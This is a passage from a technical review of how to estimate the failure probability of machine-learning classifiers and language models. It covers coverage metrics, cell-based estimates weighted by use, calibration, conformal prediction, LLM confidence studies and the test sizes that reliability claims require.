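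Retraining experiments gave no better support for coverage as evidence of reliability. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, retrained networks on test inputs with different levels of coverage, using eight models and three datasets. More coverage did not steadily improve accuracy under attack. Coverage-driven methods also made larger, more visible changes to images than PGD and similar attacks did. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, found that retraining against such attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-driven testing had uncovered. Coverage-driven testing may therefore find some defects that these attacks do not, even though it is less effective overall.

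*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) examined whether coverage works better on natural inputs than on attacks, which are unusual. The researchers used four image datasets and five networks. Because many misread images may share one cause, they grouped similar errors into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault. They found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of faults it revealed.

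Measuring the variety of the images worked better. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used a separate network to turn each image into a vector. Their "geometric diversity" is the squared volume of the shape these vectors span. Two nearly identical images span almost no volume, so they add little to the score. Test sets with higher diversity tended to reveal more faults, so diversity is useful for finding faults, though not for forecasting how often the network will fail.

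Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, extended the question to language models. For each model, they took 5,000 texts that it had classified correctly and added either 5,000 versions with harmless changes, such as a typing error that left the answer correct, or 5,000 versions with small changes that caused a wrong answer. If coverage detects errors, the versions that caused wrong answers should raise it much more than the harmless ones.

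Across 33 combinations of coverage criterion and model type, the average difference in coverage between harmless and harmful changes was about 0.3 percentage points. Several of the differences were statistically significant, but they were too small to be useful. One criterion was based on activity outside the training range. In decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, new text raised this measure whether or not the model got it wrong, by 21.6 points with the harmless changes and 22.1 points with the harmful ones.

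With a low threshold, the 5,000 correct texts gave BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, 100% neuron coverage. Adding 5,000 failures raised the test set's failure rate from 0% to 50%, but coverage stayed at 100%.

Ren and colleagues found that coverage usually rose with the variety of the texts (in 26 of the 33 combinations) and with the balance of categories (in 30). Coverage may therefore help a tester notice that a test set lacks variety. But even a criterion that tracked faults perfectly would not give a failure probability, because it counts a neuron once whether real inputs activate it every second or once a year.

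### The cell-based method

Robustness results can contribute to a reliability estimate if the assessor weights them by how often similar inputs occur in use. Zhao and colleagues developed a method that does this for classifiers by dividing the input space into small regions, which they call cells.

The assessor first makes the cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. To choose the size, Zhao and colleagues find the two closest examples with different labels and make the cells slightly smaller than the distance between them. This method relies on evidence from Yang and colleagues in 2020 that, in standard image datasets, the distance between images of different classes is much larger than the size of the disturbances robustness researchers usually study.

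The method then estimates the probability that an input in use will fall in each cell. It applies kernel density estimation to recorded inputs, which need no labels, by placing a smooth hump of probability on each one and adding the humps together. The height of the resulting surface at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's volume, approximates the cell's probability.

The assessor then needs a correct label for each cell. If the cell contains labelled examples that agree, the assessor uses their label. If they disagree, the assessor assumes that the network fails on every input in the cell. Many cells contain no examples, and for these the assessor uses the label that the network gives most often. The assessor then draws random inputs from each labelled cell and records the share that the network misclassifies. Where a formal proof shows that the network labels part of a cell correctly,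 the assessor can skip the sampling and count only the rest of the cell as failures.

The estimate is the sum of the products:

Estimated PFD = Σ P(cell) × error share of the cell

Here is an example with three cells and invented numbers.

| Cell | Probability in use | Error share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Less common | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.0025 |
| Rare | 0.05 | 0.200 | 0.0100 |

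The weighted total is 0.0132, or about 13 failures per thousand inputs. The rare cell receives 5% of the inputs but accounts for about three quarters of the failures. A plain average of the three error rates, which ignores how often inputs fall in each cell, is 0.070, more than five times the weighted total.

The last step is a confidence bound. Writing P for a cell's probability, E for its error share and V for the variance of an estimate, the method calculates

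V(total) = Σ [E² · V(P) + P² · V(E) + V(P) · V(E)]

Upper bound = estimated PFD + z · √V(total)

where z is 1.96 for 97.5% confidence. Suppose the assessor tested 1,000 inputs in each cell and knows the cell probabilities exactly. The upper bound is then 0.0156. If the rare cell's probability is itself uncertain, with a standard error of 0.01, the bound rises to 0.0178. In this example, better information about how often the rare cell occurs would narrow the bound more than further testing of the network would.

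### Results and costs of the cell-based method

Zhao and colleagues began with a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, a rail technology company, in which a network sorts points on a square into two classes. They added two artificial datasets of the same kind, one sparse and one dense. They also tried two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The running times below assume a computer evaluates the cells one after another.

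| Dataset | Cells | Error on the test set | Average over cells, ignoring use | Estimate weighted by use | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% | 42 minutes |
| Sparse points | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% | 31 minutes |
| Dense points | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% | 2.8 hours |
| MNIST | 170,000 | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.65% | 20 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% | 43 hours |

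Weighting by use cut the MNIST estimate to about a third of the plain average. It raised the estimate for the Siemens points, because the network made most of its errors near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most frequent.

The gap between the estimates and the test errors is harder to explain. The method assumes that the recorded data are a random sample of the inputs seen in use, so the two figures should roughly agree, but they differ almost tenfold for the sparse points. Zhao and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that the network is robust. Another likely cause is how the method labels empty cells. If the network misclassifies everything in an empty cell, the majority vote adopts the wrong label and the method records no errors there. The two figures are much closer for the dense points, which would leave fewer cells empty.

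The confidence bounds also look too tight. For the Siemens points, the estimate is 0.4891% and the published upper bound is 0.4899%. That bound fits the formula only if the results column headed "variance" holds standard deviations. If the column holds variances, the upper bound would be about 0.88%. The formula also treats errors in different cells as independent, although neighbouring cells share the same humps of probability and their estimates tend to be too high or too low together. Ignoring this can make the bound too tight.

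High-dimensional inputs are the main obstacle to using the method on real images. Dividing each side of a square into 250 parts gives 62,500 cells, but the same division in eight dimensions gives about 1.5 × 10¹⁹. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even splitting each pixel's range in half would produce about 10²³⁶ cells, far too many to test or to estimate probabilities for.

For the two image collections, Zhao and colleagues therefore used a network called a variational autoencoder to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers. They divided this smaller space into cells and evaluated only the most probable ones. They still tested robustness in the original pixels, around images from each chosen cell. They did not calculate variances for the image results, so those estimates have no confidence bounds.

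If the assessor leaves out the less probable cells, which account for 1% of use, and cautiously assumes that the network always fails there, the estimated failure probability cannot fall below 1%. Assuming that those cells fail as often as the tested ones gives a lower estimate, but it may be too low because networks often handle rare inputs worst. The method also assumes that inputs are spread evenly within each cell, but a change in lighting, for example, alters many pixels together.

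### Unknown distributions of disturbances

Any assessor who tests with random disturbances has to choose their distribution. Wang and colleagues developed a measure for cases where nobody knows the right one. Earlier researchers had defined probabilistic robustness as the chance that a network labels an input correctly after a random disturbance:

PR(x, ω) = probability that the network labels x + ε correctly

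where x is the input and ε is a disturbance drawn from the distribution ω. In the bracket example, if the network misses a hairline crack in seven photographs out of ten, its probabilistic robustness for that crack is 0.3. Wang and colleagues consider a whole set of possible distributions and take the lowest result:

NPPR(x) = minimum of PR(x, ω) over all distributions ω in the set

Non-parametric probabilistic robustness is the lowest probabilistic robustness score across a set of plausible distributions of disturbances. It is never higher than the ordinary score for any distribution in the set, or lower than the score for the worst possible disturbance. If the set includes every distribution within the size limit, it equals the worst-case score, because one of those distributions always produces the worst disturbance. An assessor still has to decide which distributions are plausible, but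 no longer has to pick just one.

Wang and colleagues search for the minimum with a small neural network that generates disturbances from a mixture of Gaussians. They train this network to make the classifier mislabel training images that it originally labeled correctly, then measure how often the classifier stays correct under similar disturbances on test images. ResNet18's 76.3% in the table comes from this search and is about 19 points below its result for ordinary Gaussian noise.

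The search does not always find the minimum score. The score was 73.3% when the disturbances had to follow the same distribution for every image, and 84.2% when the distribution could vary with the image. A distribution that is allowed to vary can also stay the same, so the true minimum in the second case cannot be higher than in the first. The search must therefore have missed the second minimum by at least 10.9 points. These results contradict Wang and colleagues' conclusion that allowing more dependence consistently lowers the score.

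The design of the search also affects the score. ResNet50 scored 86.8% when the search used ResNet50's own internal features to describe the images and 80.1% when it used ResNet18's. A cautious assessor could try several designs and keep the lowest score. That score could replace the cell-based method's assumption of evenly spread inputs, although it would still be an estimate of the worst case, not a guaranteed limit.

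### Prompt formatting in language models

For language models, the counterpart of pixel noise is a change in a prompt's wording or layout that preserves its meaning. The best-known example, the 76-point difference that Sclar and colleagues found in LLaMA-2-13B, was an extreme. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports their results for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. The gap between the model's best and worst prompt formats reached 56 points on one task, but the median gap over 53 tasks was 6.4 points.

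Other researchers have found large effects from different changes to the prompt. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character that separates the examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Mizrahi and colleagues with 20 models, 39 tasks and over 6.5 million test items, in which rewording the instructions changed which models ranked highest. It also cites work by Cao and colleagues on Llama-2-70B-chat, whose scores with the best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. That model was more accurate on average than the 7-billion-parameter version but slightly more sensitive to the prompt.

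Greater capability can reduce this sensitivity, however. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises a 2024 comparison by He and colleagues in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to prompt format than GPT-3.5 but still affected by it. All the models named here date from 2023 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in the strongest models of late 2026.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from the scoring. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analysed 140,000 outputs from four models on seven tasks, with five ways of specifying the answer format. Differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether the scoring program could extract an answer from the output. A person reading the reply might not care that the answer is in the wrong place, but a billing program expecting a number in a certain field would fail. The assessor has to decide which use the reliability claim covers.

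Like an attack success rate, the gap between the best and worst formats says nothing about how often each format occurs. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's users write in a style with a 2% failure rate, 9% in a style with a 5% failure rate, and 1% in a style with a 60% failure rate. The gap is 58 points, but the overall failure rate is

0.90 × 0.02 + 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.0285

or just under 3%. If another company's software puts every request into the third style, its failure rate will be 60%. That company can fix the problem by changing one template, while the chatbot's operator has to cope with whatever its users type.

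Zhao suggests describing this variation with a second distribution inside the operational profile. The profile gives the frequency of each kind of request, such as a refund query, and the second distribution gives the frequency of each way users phrase it. Researchers can collect data from messages that users have edited and sent again, or ask people to put the same request in their own words. Someone must check that each version asks for the same thing, because two sentences can look alike to a computer and still need different answers. A test that already uses a random sample of real messages includes this variation, so the assessor should not add a further allowance for it.

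## Model confidence as an estimate of reliability

A classifier attaches a confidence score to every answer, and nobody has to label the input first. The bracket network might call one photograph "good" with 99% confidence and another "good" with 62%. If such scores were trustworthy, the factory could estimate its failure rate from unlabelled photographs alone:

Estimated PFD = (1/n) Σ (1 − c)

where c is the confidence for each of n photographs taken from the belt. An average confidence of 99.3% would imply seven failures per thousand brackets. The scores could also pick out the brackets that deserve a second look, which an overall failure rate cannot do.

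The confidence scores come from a final step called softmax, which turns the network's raw scores for the labels into positive numbers that add up to 1. Softmax does not ensure that these numbers match how often the network is right.

### Calibration and discrimination

A network is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

Of 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured departures from this ideal with the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

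ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If 60% of answers have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 93%, and the other 40% have an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%, the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 5.2%.

A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence has zero calibration error, because all its answers fall into one bin where confidence matches accuracy. Its average confidence also gives the correct failure rate. But it assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers, so an inspector with time to recheck a fifth of them might as well choose at random.

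A second model assigns 99% confidence to four fifths of its answers and 54% to the rest, and is right at exactly those rates. It also has 90% accuracy and no calibration error. If the inspector takes the less confident fifth, only 1% of the remaining answers are wrong.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls this second property discrimination and measures it with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model scores 0.5, the same as random confidence values, and the second scores 0.90. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both properties, and lower is better. The first model scores 0.090 and the second scores 0.058.

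A highly accurate model is not necessarily well calibrated. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, 2023) reports little correlation between calibration and four other measures, including accuracy, across more than 500 models.

### Temperature scaling and ensembles

Guo and colleagues found calibration errors of 4% to 10% in most of the networks they tested. Deeper and wider networks tended to make fewer mistakes but to be more overconfident. One 110-layer network had a calibration error of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of 100 kinds of object.

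Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by dividing the raw scores z by a constant T before the softmax step:

Confidence = largest value of softmax(z / T)

Engineers choose the T that best fits a held-out set of labelled examples. If the bracket network's raw scores are 4 for "good" and 0 for "defective", softmax gives 98.2% confidence, and a T of 2 lowers it to 88.1%. The highest-scoring label stays the same, so accuracy does not change. On CIFAR-100, the 110-layer network's calibration error fell to 1.3%.

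With only two labels, temperature scaling does not change the order of the brackets by confidence either, so the inspector would receive the same ones as before. It also has no guarantee and relies on future inputs having the same distribution as the held-out examples.

An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained from different random starting points. Where the networks disagree, the average is less confident. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared ensembles to temperature scaling on images with 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. The table gives the median calibration error across the distorted test sets and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceeded.

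| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Calibration worsened under every method as distortion increased. On a dataset of advertisement clicks, temperature scaling gave slightly worse Brier scores than no correction after the researchers scrambled part of the data. Ensembles performed best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit while requiring about five times as much computation as one. Ensembles aren't guaranteed to be reliable either, because networks trained on the same photographs can have the same weakness and all predict the same wrong label.

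### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The painted brackets from the earlier example are unlike anything in the training photographs. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to catch such inputs before anyone relies on the network's answer. Many detectors flag an input when the network's confidence is low, or when the network's internal features for that input lie far from those of the training examples.

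Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither a network's confidence nor its learned features measure unfamiliarity. A familiar kind of bracket photographed in glare can produce low confidence, while an unfamiliar painted one can produce high confidence. The features a network learns to tell good brackets from defective ones may not reflect paint at all. Larger models, more data and training on examples of outliers did not remove the mismatch. Ovadia and colleagues had already seen the consequence when most of their networks trained on handwritten digits gave confident answers to images that were not digits.

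The factory has plenty of ordinary brackets, so it can measure how often a detector wrongly flags them. That false-alarm rate will hold as long as ordinary brackets stay the same. The factory can't measure the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses in the same way, because nobody has a representative sample of unforeseen inputs.

### Abstaining below a threshold

A selective classifier answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, developed a way to choose the threshold with a guarantee:

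P(selective risk > target) < δ

where δ is a small chance of failure that the user sets. Their algorithm tries a series of thresholds on a labelled sample. For each one, it counts the mistakes among the answered examples and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate, and it searches for the most permissive threshold whose bound meets the target. The guarantee requires the labelled sample and future inputs to be independent draws from the same distribution. It does not require calibrated confidence, because the bound comes from counted mistakes. Poor discrimination just means that the classifier has to abstain more often.

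The researchers tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network with 93.5% accuracy, using about 5,000 labelled images and a δ of 0.001.

| Target error | Share of test images answered | Error among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

Someone still has to deal with the images the network declines. With the 1% target, if people label the remaining 21.4% and get 2% of them wrong, the whole system's failure rate is

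0.786 × 0.0092 + 0.214 × 0.02 = 0.0115

or about 1.2%, compared with 6.5% for the network alone. If the declined images are hard for people too and they get 10% wrong, the rate rises to 2.9%. A reliability claim for the system therefore needs evidence about the people as well as the network.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) extends abstention to language models, which can abstain partway through their reasoning as well as before or after producing a complete answer.

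### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the true one, a rate called coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version. For example, a clinic with 500 fresh labelled images might want 90% coverage from a network that distinguishes seven skin conditions.

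1. For each of the 500 images, the clinic calculates a score, 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true label.
2. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (500 + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, which is the 451st.
3. For a new image, it includes every label whose probability is at least 1 minus that score. If the 451st score is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of 15% or more.

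With n calibration examples and an allowed error rate α, the guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(true label is in the set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

It holds for any network, but a poor one will produce large, uninformative sets. It again requires calibration examples and new inputs to be independent draws from the same distribution.

The guarantee also applies only to average coverage. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give the example of a clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. Coverage of 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients would still average just over 90%. In their experiment with seven skin conditions, the prediction sets covered ordinary moles more often than the target rate and every other condition, including melanoma, less often.

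When there are only two labels, prediction sets can be nearly useless. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a classifier meets a 90% coverage target if it returns both labels for 90% of inputs and a single wrong label for the other 10%, which makes every single-label answer wrong. A clinic that acts only on single-label sets therefore has no guarantee about their accuracy and should use the threshold method instead.

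Coverage can fall below its target when the data change. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks on tissue images from three clinics, and the prediction sets missed their coverage target on images from two others. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that nearly all combinations of network and method missed a 90% coverage target on altered versions of ImageNet.

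The largest failures here come from models simpler than deep networks, but the coverage guarantee and its condition are the same for both. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that coverage for kidney disease models fell to between 22% and 25% on a new hospital population, against a target of 90%. Two of the models still gave a single answer for at least 99% of patients, so about three quarters of patients received a single wrong answer from them.

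Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested boosted decision trees on eight supply-chain prediction tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Standard statistical tests detected a change in the data for all eight tasks, but their results had almost no relation to the size of the drop. A model's reliance on its most important input feature, which Lee could calculate before deployment, was a better warning sign. It had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the drop in coverage across the eight tasks, but only 0.43 when Lee used neural networks instead of boosted trees.

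### Stated confidence in language models

Users can ask a language model how likely its answer is to be right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) put this question to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They preregistered the study, fixing the analysis plan in advance. The models' average confidence was 88%, but their average accuracy was 79%.

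In one test, the models were overconfident on hard cases and underconfident on easy ones. They guessed a person's age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, they stated 34.2% when the true chance was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. Lowering every confidence score would therefore make the estimates for easy cases worse. On this test, models trained to reason at length had an average calibration error of 3.7%, compared with 15.0% for the others.

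ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, most of them newer. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. A human volunteer scored 0.105 despite answering only 70.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.7% for the Gemini model. The volunteer's confidence was informative enough to make up for most of the extra mistakes.

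Overconfidence is much greater on long tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks, then asked a second agent built on the same model to inspect each result and estimate the chance that it was correct. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list unsolved geometry problems that it had at least an even chance of solving, then had it try to solve them. After an audit, 87 problems remained.

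| Model and task | Average stated chance of success | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, software | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, software | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, software | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, unsolved problems | 62% | 10% | 0.71 |

The model's estimates for the mathematical problems were useless as probabilities but helpful for choosing problems. It solved 4 of the 17 problems with estimates of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. The average estimate may exaggerate how overconfident the model is in general, because a list of the problems with the highest estimates will also include the worst overestimates.

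For the coding agents, the ranking itself was poor. Kaddour and colleagues recalibrated GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates with Platt scaling, a relative of temperature scaling, and cut the calibration error from 42% to 1%. But this correction does not reorder the estimates, so the AUROC remains close to chance. Like the scores of the model that always states 90%, the corrected scores are right on average but hardly help a reviewer decide which code to check.

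Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found better results on short factual questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, a small study of two models. On 99 trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.96 for one model and 0.94 for the other. But rewording the confidence question without changing its meaning moved the stated confidence for 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% threshold. Asking the trivia question again was a weaker check, since six of the models' 17 errors recurred identically in all three repeat attempts.

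Researchers are also looking for better signals of reliability than a model's stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about accuracy, but that their stated confidence does not match it. The paper's method adjusts the activity to bring the two closer. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) estimates an agent's chance of success from its whole sequence of steps, which improved calibration and discrimination on eight benchmarks. Both methods still need to learn from known outcomes.

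### Confidence in a reliability claim

Even a small calibration error can be large relative to a low failure rate. A model's average confidence can differ from its accuracy by as much as its expected calibration error. Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network had an expected calibration error of 0.83% on CIFAR-10 after temperature scaling. If the bracket network had the same calibration error and an average confidence of 99.3%, its true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1.5%. To narrow that range, the factory would have to label more brackets from its own belt, which would give the failure rate directly.

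Confidence can make the labels go further. It can define the groups for a stratified test, as in the earlier example with 500 labels. It can also adjust a random sample that happens to be unusually easy or hard, much as PPI++ does with the verdicts of model judges:

Estimated PFD = average of (1 − c) over all photographs + average of [F − (1 − c)] over the labelled sample

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network's confidence implies a failure rate of 0.45% over 100,000 photographs. In a random sample of 2,000, it implies 8 failures, but the inspector finds 14. The correction is 6/2,000, or 0.30 percentage points, and the estimate is 0.75%. The sample alone would have given 0.70%, because it contained slightly fewer doubtful brackets than the belt as a whole. The estimate is right on average even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, since the observed failures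 correct them.

Sending low-confidence cases to people can lower the failure rate, but reviewers then miss the errors a model makes with high confidence. Suppose a factory uses a network to check steel brackets, and an inspector looks only at the low-confidence ones. If a new steel produces cracks that the network labels "good" with 99% confidence, the inspector will see none of those brackets. The factory also needs to check a random sample of the high-confidence brackets.

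## How much testing a reliability claim needs

Suppose two suppliers each offer the bracket factory a network that scored 100% on photographs from the factory's own belt. One supplier tested 100 photographs and the other tested 10,000. A network that fails on 2% of brackets has a 13% chance of passing the first test without a mistake and practically no chance of passing the second. A supplier who bases a reliability claim on a score therefore has to state which failure rates the test rules out, and with what confidence.

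### Tests without failures

If each demand fails independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is at most p, the tester needs a test that a system with a failure probability of p would pass no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

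| Claimed limit on the failure probability | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The first supplier can therefore claim a failure rate below about 3%, and the second a rate below 0.03%.

As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, "95% confidence" here means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on what the assessor knew beforehand.

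Such a test rejects many good systems. A system with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of passing 2,995 tests without a failure, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. A tester can allow for one failure by planning about 4,740 tests, or for two by planning about 6,300. The tester has to choose the plan in advance, because extending a test after too many failures gives a bad system extra chances to pass. If engineers retrain the network after a failure, the count starts again.

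An imperfect oracle also increases the number of tests needed. If the inspector misses a tenth of the failures at random, the factory needs about 3,330 tests instead of 2,995.

### Very high reliability

Some systems have far stricter targets. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical aircraft systems. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

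They asked what an observer could conclude from a long run without failures. For an observer with no prior opinion and a system with a constant failure rate, they derived

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 1,000 such hours, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method available at the time could validate such targets for complex software.

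According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for systems at its strictest safety level but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found it still valid. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but a long simulation leaves doubts about whether the simulator and the oracle are right. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, that other writers had attributed to them. What testing can show depends on the system, the budget and the confidence required.

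The reliability of self-driving cars is hard to show by testing because fatal accidents are rare even with human drivers. Zhao, Salako and colleagues use the American rate for 2013, 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle does at least as well, its developer needs 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years. Showing that the vehicle is 100 times safer would take the same fleet over 1,200 years. The cars would also have to drive on representative roads, and their software could not change during the test in ways that matter for safety.

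Medical targets can be more modest. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where the human work that the robot replaces goes wrong fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. To show that a network misses at most 1% of tumours, a hospital needs to test it on 299 scans that contain tumours, with no misses. If one patient in 200 has a tumour, getting that many scans would take a random sample of about 60,000 patients.

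The hospital could instead test the network on stored scans of known tumours. But these may be easier to see than the tumours doctors missed, in which case the test would use easier demands than the network will face in use.

### Evidence from design and verification

Engineers can also support a reliability claim with evidence other than test results, such as who built the system, how it was built and what has been proved about it. Littlewood and Strigini agree that this evidence counts, but they argue that it is seldom strong enough to support extreme targets.

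Suppose a company has used the same development method on ten projects, and all ten products met their reliability targets. For an observer who started with no opinion, the chance that the next product will succeed is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%. Even this figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between software projects. A proof applies only to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining a good development record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect a dramatic gain.

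For less extreme targets, design evidence can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Bayesian methods include this evidence through the prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires less from the assessor than the range of priors needed for HIP-LLM. The assessor states only a partial belief, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least confidence in the claim.

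Zhao, Salako and colleagues apply it to self-driving cars as follows.

1. The assessor states a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the vehicle's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. Part of the support might come from verifying a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop without using machine learning.
2. Infinitely many prior distributions fit this belief. The method considers all of them.
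3. It finds the worst one for the claim being tested. After a drive without deaths, that prior has only two possible fatality rates. It assigns 90% probability to the highest rate that the stated belief allows. It assigns the other 10% to a rate only just above the claimed limit, because a vehicle there breaks the limit but is still as likely as possible to complete the test without a death.
4. Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest confidence that the evidence can justify:

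Confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here θ is the assessor's prior confidence (0.9), ε is the fatality rate in the stated belief (1.09 per 10 billion miles), p is the claimed limit (1.09 per 100 million miles) and n is the number of miles without a death. The assessor sets the confidence to 95% and solves for n.

With 90% prior confidence, the required mileage is 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million that the zero-failure bound requires. With 10% prior confidence, it is 476 million. The two approaches require the same mileage when prior confidence is about 49%, although "confidence" means something different in each. Someone who starts with 95% confidence needs no miles, so the reasons for the prior deserve as much scrutiny as the driving record.

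The formula cannot support a limit stricter than ε, however long the test. If a death occurs during the test, the method also needs the lowest fatality rate that anyone could believe possible, an input that has no effect on a failure-free test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues set this rate at one per million billion miles to allow for events such as a tyre bursting. Under their theorem, a single death then raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. If the assessor could justify a lowest rate of one per 10 billion miles, the requirement would be about 500 million miles, roughly a third as much.

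The worst prior also depends on the quantity being estimated. Zhao, Salako and colleagues show that a prior that is cautious about the chance of meeting a limit can give an overoptimistic estimate of another quantity, such as the average fatality rate.

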